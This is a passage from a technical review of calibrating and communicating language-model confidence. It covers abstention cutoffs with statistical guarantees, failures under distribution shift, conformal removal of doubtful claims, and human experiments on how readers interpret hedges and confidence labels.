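so a system does better than silence only if its accuracy among the answers it gives is above *τ*. Other common scores put a price on abstaining without stating it. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. A model that rarely answers can therefore look terrible or excellent, depending on the score. Its remedy for comparing a model trained to abstain with a confidence cutoff is to set the cutoff so that both answer the same share of questions, and then compare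 their error rates.

The alternative to accepting an answer is often a human review, which has its own cost. If a review costs *C*ᵣ and a wrong automatic action costs *C*ₑ, accepting is cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *C*ᵣ/*C*ₑ.

For an error that costs as much as ten reviews, the cutoff is 0.9. Brom and Weigang applied this formula to the overconfident probabilities from the unmodified multilingual version of Laya. The average cost per Portuguese request was equivalent to 0.99 reviews with the raw probabilities and 0.79 after recalibration. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, the averages were 3.04 and 1.28. Jev's probabilities needed less correction. At the ten-to-one ratio, the formula gave a cost of 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 from a cutoff fitted to labelled cases.

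Recalibration is therefore one way to supply the missing level. The isotonic fit described earlier estimates a success rate of 1 for the top three of the ten claims and 2/3 or less for the rest, so a cutoff of 0.8 accepts exactly those three. But three correct claims are very weak evidence for a success rate of 1. Even if the true success rate were 37%, all three would be right about 5% of the time.

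### Choosing a cutoff that keeps a promise

The same calculation gives the number of cases needed. If the true error rate among accepted claims is 5%, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. Someone who checks 59 random accepted claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If they find one error, the required number rises to 93. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

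The person must check a random sample of the claims the rule would accept, and must choose the rule before checking them. If they try many cutoffs on the same sample and keep the one that looks best, its good result is more likely to be luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the error rate of a cutoff chosen on sample data as a separate question from whether the confidence scores are calibrated.

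*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that allows for this. It sorts *m* labelled cases by confidence and searches for the lowest safe cutoff by repeatedly halving the range. At each cutoff, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates the highest true error rate compatible with that count. The search tries about log₂ *m* cutoffs, so the procedure divides the permitted chance of failure by that number. With 1,000 labelled cases it tries ten, so a cutoff with no errors needs 104 accepted cases instead of 59 to support the 5% claim.

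The procedure needs scores that rank the cases, but they don't have to be calibrated probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv write that an ideal score need provide only "coherent *ranking* rather than absolute probability values". The bound still holds if the ranking is bad, but fewer cases can be accepted. They tested the procedure on networks that classify photographs. For a network with about 93.5% accuracy on ten kinds of object, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 1% while accepting 79% of the pictures. The measured error rate on accepted new pictures was 0.92%.

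*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It computes an upper bound on the error rate at each cutoff, then picks the most permissive cutoff whose bound meets the target. A simpler method would use the error rate in the sample instead of the bound. Brom and Weigang measured how often that simpler method fails.

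They treated 2,000 labelled requests as the whole population, drew samples of 1,000 from it 10,000 times, chose a cutoff on each sample and then looked up its accuracy on all 2,000. They compared the simple method with several rules, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's and one called Learn then Test. Learn then Test starts from the strictest cutoff and works down. At each step, it calculates how likely a result at least as good as the one observed would be if the true accuracy only just met the target. It stops when that chance rises above 5%. These are the results in Portuguese for a promise of 99% accuracy:

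| Model | Rule | Samples where the promise failed | Requests decided without review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Sample error rate | 38.6% | 848 |
| | Learn then Test | 1.4% | 338 |
| | Geifman and El-Yaniv | 0.2% | 156 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Sample error rate | 40.8% | 953 |
| | Learn then Test | 1.9% | 851 |
| | Geifman and El-Yaniv | 0.2% | 776 |

The simple method lowers the cutoff until accuracy in the sample only just meets the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it. In 147 of 190 such evaluations, covering several datasets and many languages, the true accuracy fell below the target in more than the permitted 5% of samples, while Learn then Test exceeded that limit in none. Learn then Test sent more answers for review, and the increase was much larger for Jev, partly because Jev rounds its probabilities, which leaves few possible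 cutoffs. A sample in which a rule accepted nothing counted as meeting the target, so the last column matters as much as the failure rate.

Rules of this kind depend almost entirely on the order of the scores. For the fine-tuned version of Laya, one such rule accepted 882 requests per 1,000 without recalibration and 883 when the probabilities were recalibrated first. Overconfidence, which made the cost formula expensive, hardly matters here. This supports the view that the ordering is the usable part of the signal, as long as someone has a few hundred marked cases.

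The guarantee applies to the accepted answers as a whole and may fail badly for some kinds of question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees that also hold within each group, but each group then needs enough labelled cases of its own. When Brom and Weigang set a separate cutoff for each of 59 kinds of request, each kind had about 17 labelled cases, and a rule that required evidence of 99% accuracy accepted nothing.

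### What happens when the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that both come from the same mix. Brom and Weigang show that this assumption can easily fail.

They chose cutoffs on clean text so that accepted answers would be 95% accurate, then added ordinary typing errors and similar noise. Jev's overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average, but its accepted answers missed the 95% target in nine of 12 conditions. The fine-tuned Laya's missed it in 11 of 12. In a separate test, they searched for the single most damaging typo in each request, and that typo changed 27.5% of the fine-tuned Laya's decisions in Portuguese. The decisions changed by one, two or three typos had a median probability of 0.9999 beforehand.

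Language had a similar effect. With a cutoff chosen on English requests, Jev's accuracy on accepted requests reached the promised 95% in only eight of 51 other language settings, although its ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all of them. Its accuracy on accepted English requests was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the promised level. Because Jev accepted almost every request, any loss of accuracy in another language lowered accuracy on accepted requests by about the same amount. Accuracy stayed at or above 95% in every language setting that lost at most 1.1 points and fell below it in every setting that lost 1.2 or more. An overseer can calculate this margin before deployment to see how little accuracy can be lost before the promised level is missed.

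The fine-tuned Laya was right on 97.5% of the original sample and 96.5% of new requests from the same collection. That one-point drop was enough to make a 99% guarantee chosen by Learn then Test fail in 30% of samples.

A fixed checking budget is less fragile, because if accuracy drops uniformly, the least certain answers are still the best ones to check. But this only works if the ordering holds after the change, and it may not. Brom and Weigang cite a study of Indonesian regional languages in which Jev's calibration error didn't grow but its ranking of its own errors got worse.

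For a system in use, the remedy is to keep labelling cases and updating the cutoff. In two simulations where the requests changed and accuracy fell, a model with a fixed cutoff was below its target accuracy in 94% and 96% of the later batches. Resetting the cutoff for every batch of 500 requests reduced this to 37% and 21%, but people had to label 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, which removed much of the saving from automatic decisions.

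Sometimes no confidence cutoff can select answers that are accurate enough. In one test, the models saw only a political claim and had to predict which of six ratings a fact-checker gave it. Jev was right on only 45% of the 20 answers it was most confident about, and no rule accepted any answer at a target accuracy of 90%. When the six ratings were merged into two, the 100 most confident answers were 95% to 97% accurate, but a verdict of "roughly true" or "roughly false" may not be what the user wanted.

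### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

The methods described so far accept or reject a whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete the least certain claims and keep the rest. Their method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 80%, that the shortened answer contains no false claims.

The procedure starts with *n* answers whose claims people have marked. For each answer, it finds the safe cutoff, which is the lowest score at which every claim above the cutoff is true. In the ten-claim example, the most confident error is claim 4, so model A's safe cutoff lies just above 0.96 and three claims survive. The procedure then sorts the *n* safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

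⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 marked answers and a target of 80%, this is the 41st. If the next question comes from the same mix, its own safe cutoff is equally likely to take any position among the 51, so the chance that the chosen cutoff is high enough is at least 41/51, or 80.4%.

The safe cutoff depends on the most confident false claim in each answer, so even an ordering with a good AUROC, such as the one in this example, can require withholding half of the true claims. If an answer's most confident claim is false, every claim in it has to be withheld. An empty answer counts as correct, so a guarantee of correctness doesn't ensure that the output is useful.

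Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-marked answers for each of three tasks. They scored each claim by counting how many of five fresh answers contained it and used stated confidence to break ties. In biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. The share rose by about 15 points when the method removed about a quarter of the claims from answers to questions that people had typed into Google, and by about the same amount when it removed about a tenth from answers to mathematics problems. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted the date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the career history.

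The 80% is an average over questions and over possible sets of marked answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose the cutoff on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Each half had only 25 answers, so some of that variation comes from the small test sets.

One cutoff applies to every answer, so the scores must be comparable between answers as well as within them. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried scores based on each claim's rank within its own answer. The share of claims removed then varied much less from answer to answer, but slightly more claims had to be removed on average. This suggests that comparing scores between answers helped only a little.

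Deleting claims is riskier in an argument, where a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore uses a graph of which claims follow from which, and requires the remaining steps to make sense together as well as be true. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the theory assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

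### Choosing between a person's judgment and the model's

Li and Steyvers' rule is that a person should take the model's answer only where it is at least as reliable as the person's own. They derive the stated confidence at which the person should switch to the model's.

Suppose the person is right with probability *h* on every question and the model is right with probability *θ* overall. Write the model's stated confidence *c* on the log-odds scale as *x* = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), and let logit(*p*) stand for log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Li and Steyvers assume that *x* follows a bell curve centred on *μ*₁ when the model is right and one centred on *μ*₀ when it is wrong, both with standard deviation *σ*. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the model is right once the person has seen its confidence:

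logit(*θ*) + ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ*²) × (*x* − (*μ*₁ + *μ*₀)/2)

The first term is what the person would believe without seeing the confidence, and the second adjusts this up or down. The person should switch where the total equals logit(*h*), which happens at

*x*\* = (*μ*₁ + *μ*₀)/2 + *σ*²(logit(*h*) − logit(*θ*))/(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀).

If a person is right 55% of the time and an assistant is right 66% of the time, with *μ*₀ = 0, *μ*₁ = 1 and *σ* = 1, the switch point is *x*\* = 0.04, or a stated confidence of 51%. For a second assistant that ranks its answers identically but states higher confidence throughout, with *μ*₀ = 2 and *μ*₁ = 3, the switch point is a stated confidence of 88%.

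The accuracy that the person can reach with the best switch point is

*h*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ*, *r* = (logit(*h*) − logit(*θ*))/*d* − *d*/2, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The distance *d* also fixes AUROC, which equals Φ(*d*/√2). The overall level of confidence has dropped out of the formula, so both assistants can bring this person to 71%. But a person who used the first assistant's switch point with the second would follow nearly all of its advice and get only about 66%. The ordering determines how much help is available, and the person needs the level to get it.

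Under this theory, better discrimination can make up for lower accuracy, but only if the person is right often enough without help. Someone who is almost always wrong alone should follow the assistant every time, so only the assistant's accuracy matters.

Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 110 people, each working with one of five simulated assistants. In each of 100 trials, a person watched coloured dots move for three seconds, said which of four colours was the most common, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the assistant's answer and its confidence on the same scale and could revise their own. The correct answer appeared at the end of every trial.

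The last column below is the accuracy that the formula gives for each group's unaided accuracy.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

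People did better with assistants that ranked their answers better, and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant with 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 helped people as much as the best of the more accurate ones, and significantly more than the other three. People's results also came close to the values the formula gave. In principle, their results could have been higher, because the formula doesn't account for people knowing which of their own answers they are less sure of.

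The setting was unusually favourable, though, because people saw numbers instead of hedges and were shown the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what 70% meant from their particular assistant. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. The large gains also came at AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.99, while recent language models usually reach 0.6 to 0.8 when they state their confidence. Accuracy after advice was only two points higher at an AUROC of 0.76 than at 0.50, which could easily be chance with about 22 people per group.

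Lee and colleagues make a broader case for discrimination in a review article with no new data. They note that people trust an AI system more when it expresses high confidence, even when its answers are no more accurate. Confidence is useful advice only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, so they argue that a system should also report how well its confidence does this, along with its long-run accuracy.

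Their main evidence comes from pairs of people. In experiments by Bahrami and colleagues, two people each judged which of two displays contained a pattern with higher contrast, and discussed the answer when they disagreed. When both members saw the contrast about equally well, the pair did better than its better member, and a model in which they shared their confidence fit the results well. When one member was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs gained more when their members' confidence better distinguished right judgments from wrong ones.

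Chatbot users may need feedback even though it made no difference to the pairs in Bahrami's experiments. Two people who talk over each disagreement can work out what the other means by "fairly sure", and they probably use such phrases in similar ways to begin with. A user who sees "70%" from an unfamiliar model has neither advantage.

Lee and colleagues recognise that few users would know what to do with a raw statistic such as a meta-*d*′ of 3.2. They propose a thermometer-style scale from "no metacognitive sensitivity" to "high metacognitive sensitivity", or five to ten minutes of training with examples of a good and a bad assistant. They also suggest that an outside program might have to do the measuring, because the system's own report could be biased. The scale would indicate whether the model's confidence is worth considering, but users would still need to learn at what confidence level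 to switch. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the scale would help people more than the system's percentage of correct answers alone. Li and Steyvers's experiment doesn't settle this, since people saw each assistant's answers and confidence but no summary of how well the two matched.

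## How people read hedges

Unlike the people in Li and Steyvers's experiment, most chatbot users see words instead of percentages and never learn which claims were true. Wording that ranks claims by confidence can help these users only if they recognize which phrase is stronger and act on the difference. In experiments, people correctly order hedges that differ widely in strength, but they are much worse at judging how likely a hedged claim is to be true. They also follow a misplaced hedge about as readily as a well-placed one.

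### What "likely" means to different people

Psychologists call words such as "likely" and "doubtful" verbal probabilities, and for decades they have asked people to turn them into numbers. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews this research and reports general agreement at the group level but large differences between individuals, which most people underestimate. In one study, people's translations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* brings together 24 studies of 145 terms. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" averaged 84%, but individual readings varied widely between and within studies.

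Official definitions of hedges vary, and readers don't always follow them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for 66% to 100%, while NATO uses it for 60% to 90%. *Verbal probabilities* compared people's readings of seven phrases with the guidelines of the US intelligence services. The match was almost perfect for "roughly even chance" and poorer for "likely" and "unlikely". People gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the guidelines do and "almost certainly" a lower one. Even if a model followed the guidelines exactly, people would therefore read its answers as less certain than intended at both ends of the scale.

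People can disagree widely about what probability a hedge conveys and still rank claims in the same order, because most people are fairly consistent in how they interpret hedges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who always takes it to mean at least 75%. Both would still rank a "likely" claim above an "unlikely" one.

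Work by the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, which Teigen describes, helps to explain how this is possible. They treat the meaning of a phrase as a curve over the scale from 0 to 100%, high where the phrase fits well and low where it fits badly. The curves for "possible" and "likely" can overlap a great deal while their peaks stay in the same order. When the peaks of two phrases are close together, I expect readers to disagree about the order as well.

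*CAPphrase* describes Kucharski's online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people both chose the stronger phrase in pairs such as "likely" and "probable" and gave each of 19 phrases a value from 0 to 100%.

Even one reader's ordering of hedges can change with context. Teigen notes that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and that patients often recognise the understatement. A reader who makes the same allowance for a chatbot will read "possibly" as a higher probability in a sentence about cancer than in one about a film's release date. This is one more reason to compare hedges within a topic rather than across topics.

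### How strongly a phrase moves its reader

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by a given phrase, in a simulated trivia task.

| Phrase before the answer | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
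| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The broad order is unsurprising. The finer differences are less reliable, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase. If so, "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" differ by only four people, and "I am sure" (84%) and "I'm sure" (88%) differ by one.

People's reliance on these phrases varies far more than the accuracy of the answers. In the same paper's tests of models, accuracy differed by 21 points between emphatic and hedged answers, while people's reliance differed by roughly 90 points. A small difference in accuracy can sensibly produce a large difference in reliance if people rely on every answer whose probability of being right is above some cutoff. But people who rely on "I am certain" 96% of the time are accepting answers that, from these models, were wrong almost half the time.

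The models' most common hedge by far was "I'm not sure", followed by variants such as "not entirely sure" and "not completely sure". Readers reject nearly all of these, so the models' hedges gave them little more than two levels to work with.

### What readers pick up from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which came from the probabilities of the answer letters for multiple-choice questions and from p(true) for trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study.

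In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning people's confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

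The people's AUROCs are averages of per-person figures, so differences in how people use the scale can't explain the discrimination gap. The choice of questions may have widened the gap somewhat. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the model's confidence over its range, which makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones using that confidence.

People may have had few hedges to interpret, so the results don't show that they misread the models' hedges. The default explanation that the paper prints, about two colliding carts, states the answer and argues for it without hedging. If most of the explanations were like this, the AUROC of about 0.6 shows how well readers could judge answers from fluent argument and their own knowledge. That knowledge didn't help much. With GPT-3.5, people who rated themselves as more expert in a topic had an AUROC of 0.600, against 0.579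 for the rest, and the data gave no good evidence of a real difference.

### Three phrases and three lengths

In the second experiment, with another 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and its explanation (long, short or none). The stated confidence was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

For every model and both kinds of question, readers were less confident in answers with "not sure" than in those with "somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "sure". In each comparison, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. Readers can therefore order three plainly different phrases, but this doesn't show that they could order closer phrases such as "probably" and "presumably".

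People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones 34. People's average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the phrase and the answer. So readers judge confidence by length as well as by hedging. In a long answer, they might well trust a doubtful claim with three sentences of support more than a solid one stated in passing, though this experiment didn't test claims within an answer.

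Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the phrase did match the model's confidence. They set two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, and applied this rule to the model's confidence *p*:

- "not sure" if *p* ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < *p* ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if *p* > θ₂

They kept only the trials in which the person happened to see the phrase the rule would have chosen, which should be about a third of all trials. In these trials, both gaps were smaller than with the default explanations for all three models.

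This is a fair way to estimate how people respond to a single well-chosen phrase, because each person saw a randomly chosen phrase. But nobody in the experiment used a model whose hedges were informative throughout. Over 40 questions with such a model, people might learn to give its hedges more weight, and they might notice that its "sure" answers were sometimes wrong. The thresholds were also fitted to the data, although the results apparently didn't depend much on their exact values.

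Matching the phrase to the model's confidence helped people judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help people who don't have a better one, as Li and Steyvers's theory of numerical advice also implies.

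### A general drop in trust and a selective one

Hedges can make people trust a model less without making them any better at choosing what to trust. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher needs to know how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Call these shares *a* and *b*. The earlier formula for a yes-or-no signal then gives

reader's AUROC = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

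A general drop lowers *a* and *b* together and leaves the AUROC where it was. A selective drop lowers *b* more than *a*.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health information reduced trust on every subscale. People who saw the warnings rated their overall trust at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for those who saw none. The warnings didn't make people more confident in deciding when to use a model. Confidence was slightly lower with warnings (3.85) than without (3.97).

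A hedge applies to a particular answer, so it could help readers decide whether to rely on that answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. In two groups, half of the responses began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could follow links or search the web.

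People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (74.8% against 80.9%) and were right more often (72.8% against 63.9%). Hedges with general wording instead of the first person had weaker effects that chance could explain. People with no AI were right most often (74.2%), which is less surprising given that the AI was right only half the time.

The gain in accuracy looks like evidence of selective trust, but the details point more towards general caution. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Their figures for accuracy can be turned into rates of agreement:

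| Hedge | AI's answer | Agreement, unhedged | Agreement, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| | Wrong | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| General | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| | Wrong | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Agreement fell by more percentage points for wrong answers than for right ones. With the first-person hedge, it fell 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.0 for right ones. But agreement with right answers was close to 100%, where the same change in odds moves it by fewer points. The first-person hedge cut the odds of agreement by about 30% for both right and wrong answers, and the general hedge cut them by 73% for right answers and 47% for wrong ones. Measured by odds, there is no sign that readers discounted wrong answers more. The breakdown was exploratory, and each figure has a wide margin of error.

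The benefit extended to unhedged answers. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged response and 73.6% of questions with an unhedged one, both well above the 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Hedging half the responses may have made people more careful with all of them. The added accuracy probably came from their own web searches, which they reported using for 34.1% of hedged responses and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

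A hedge that prompts people to use a search engine can be useful even if it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. But searching takes time, and people may do it less once they notice that the hedges are uninformative. Some participants already doubted that the hedges reflected the system's confidence. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 people cited some difficulty in answering the question, but a few suggested that it was avoiding liability or had instructions not to give medical advice. People who attribute hedges to company policy have no reason to use them to judge which answers the system is more confident in.

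Evidence from ordinary use is limited. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, slightly more with asking than with disputing. The records don't show whether the answers were right or whether users looked anything up elsewhere, so it's unclear whether the distrust was selective or general.

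### Marking doubt inside an answer

A single hedge at the start of a response doesn't show the reader which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three more detailed displays with a plain response. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw the response with less probable words shaded in darker red. The 192 participants answered eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the AI was again right on half of them.

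| Display | Agreement when AI was right | Agreement when AI was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| Score for whole response | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Scores for arguments | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it increased trust in general. One possible reason is that most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so most of the response would have little or no shading. Readers could take that as a sign that the facts are reliable.

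People who saw the scores for arguments were less confident in their own final answers than people with no display (3.96 against 4.25 on a five-point scale), but they also checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Looking at the diagram may have felt like checking the answer.

These results don't show that readers would ignore a good ordering. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select responses for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and they suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy didn't improve. The displays also used different kinds of scores, with the shading based on token probabilities and the other two on scores the model stated. Since people gave one yes-or-no answer per question, the experiment couldn't show whether the shading helped anyone find a false detail.

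### Labels beside a single answer

The largest experiment tested the level of confidence when readers had almost no other levels to compare it with. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a physics problem, snake plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree".

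People rated answers with a high-confidence sign as slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence sign, 3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. They rated right answers above wrong ones by almost the same amount. The sign had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so it changed how much people trusted answers in general.

Warren and colleagues then told people whether the answer was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. The differences in trust between types of confidence indicator disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Seeing an indicator once evidently affects a person's opinion of a chatbot much less than one known mistake does, but readers still need indicators before they find out whether an answer is right.

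Confident mistakes reduced trust in the chatbot more than hesitant ones did, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Such indicators would protect the chatbot's reputation, but they wouldn't help readers choose between answers.

Eight chatbot users interviewed about confidence percentages understood them in different ways. Some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Under any of these readings, 85% is better than 30%, so people can agree on the order while disagreeing about what the number means. In a separate survey of 1,000 chatbot users, asking the chatbot for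 a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

### The same level with different targets

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to separating relative order from absolute level. In its experiment, 210 participants read dialogues from recorded puzzle games. In each game, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks one from a set of 24, but the person can't see which piece it picked. Participants judged whether each pick was right and said whether they would accept it. The model was right only 36% of the time in these games.

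One group saw the model's original messages, which were often vague. Another saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw these descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one of these groups, Poelitz and colleagues used the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong picks and none of the correct ones. For the other, they hedged the picks where the model's stated beliefs were most uncertain. A fifth group saw the original messages and the model's board.

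| What people saw | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Right picks accepted | Wrong picks accepted | Reader's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.50 |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| With description, hedges on wrong picks | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.69 |
| With description, hedges from model's beliefs | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.55 |
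| Original message and board | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.67 |

The last column applies the formula above to the acceptance rates. The model sounded about equally unsure in both hedged groups, but the well-placed hedges made people's trust much more selective. The hedges from the model's own beliefs did no better than the description alone and may have done worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Those beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5 on the picks in this study, so the hedges were placed almost at random.

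Readers also responded to misplaced hedges. They accepted wrong picks 41% of the time when the picks carried a hedge based on the model's beliefs, and 57% of the time when the same picks had no hedge. For right picks, acceptance was 49% with the hedge and 87% without it. Readers had little way to tell whether a hedge was deserved, so the quality of their decisions depended on the quality of the ordering they were given.

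The well-placed hedges also changed how people read messages without hedges. Unhedged wrong picks sounded less confident to them than to the group with descriptions alone (69.9 against 85.0), and they accepted fewer of these picks (37% against 51%). As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedging in some messages seems to make people warier of everything the model writes.

Whether such wariness helps depends on how often the model is right. If a share *π* of its answers is right, the share of good decisions (accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one) is

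*πa* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *b*).

With *π* at 0.36, as in this experiment, well-placed hedges raise the share of good decisions from 56% with descriptions alone to 67%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong picks at the same rates as before, the share would be 75% with descriptions alone, 73% with well-placed hedges and 59% with hedges from the model's beliefs. The small loss of right answers would outweigh the errors caught, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. People would probably adapt to a better model, so these figures are only a rough guide. But experiments in which the AI is wrong at least half the time will tend to make any kind of caution look helpful.

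### The missing test

Poelitz and colleagues changed the order of the hedges while the overall level stayed about the same, but they did so across the turns of a dialogue. None of these experiments varies order and level separately among the claims of one answer, which is what readers of a long response face. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an output reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct responses. The highlighting marks doubt in the right place, but highlighted text differs from plain text in both order and level.

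A direct test could use answers with ten claims each, some false, in four versions. Two versions would put the stronger hedges on the false claims, one with mild hedges overall and one with heavy hedges. The other two would shuffle the same hedges among the claims. Readers would choose three claims to check and estimate the probability that each of the ten was true. If they use the relative strength of the hedges and ignore the overall level, the mild and heavy versions should lead them to check the same claims. If heavy hedging makes them distrust the whole answer or stop noticing hedges, they should choose worse in the heavy version, even though its hedges order the claims just as well.

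## What confidence training improves and which errors it leaves

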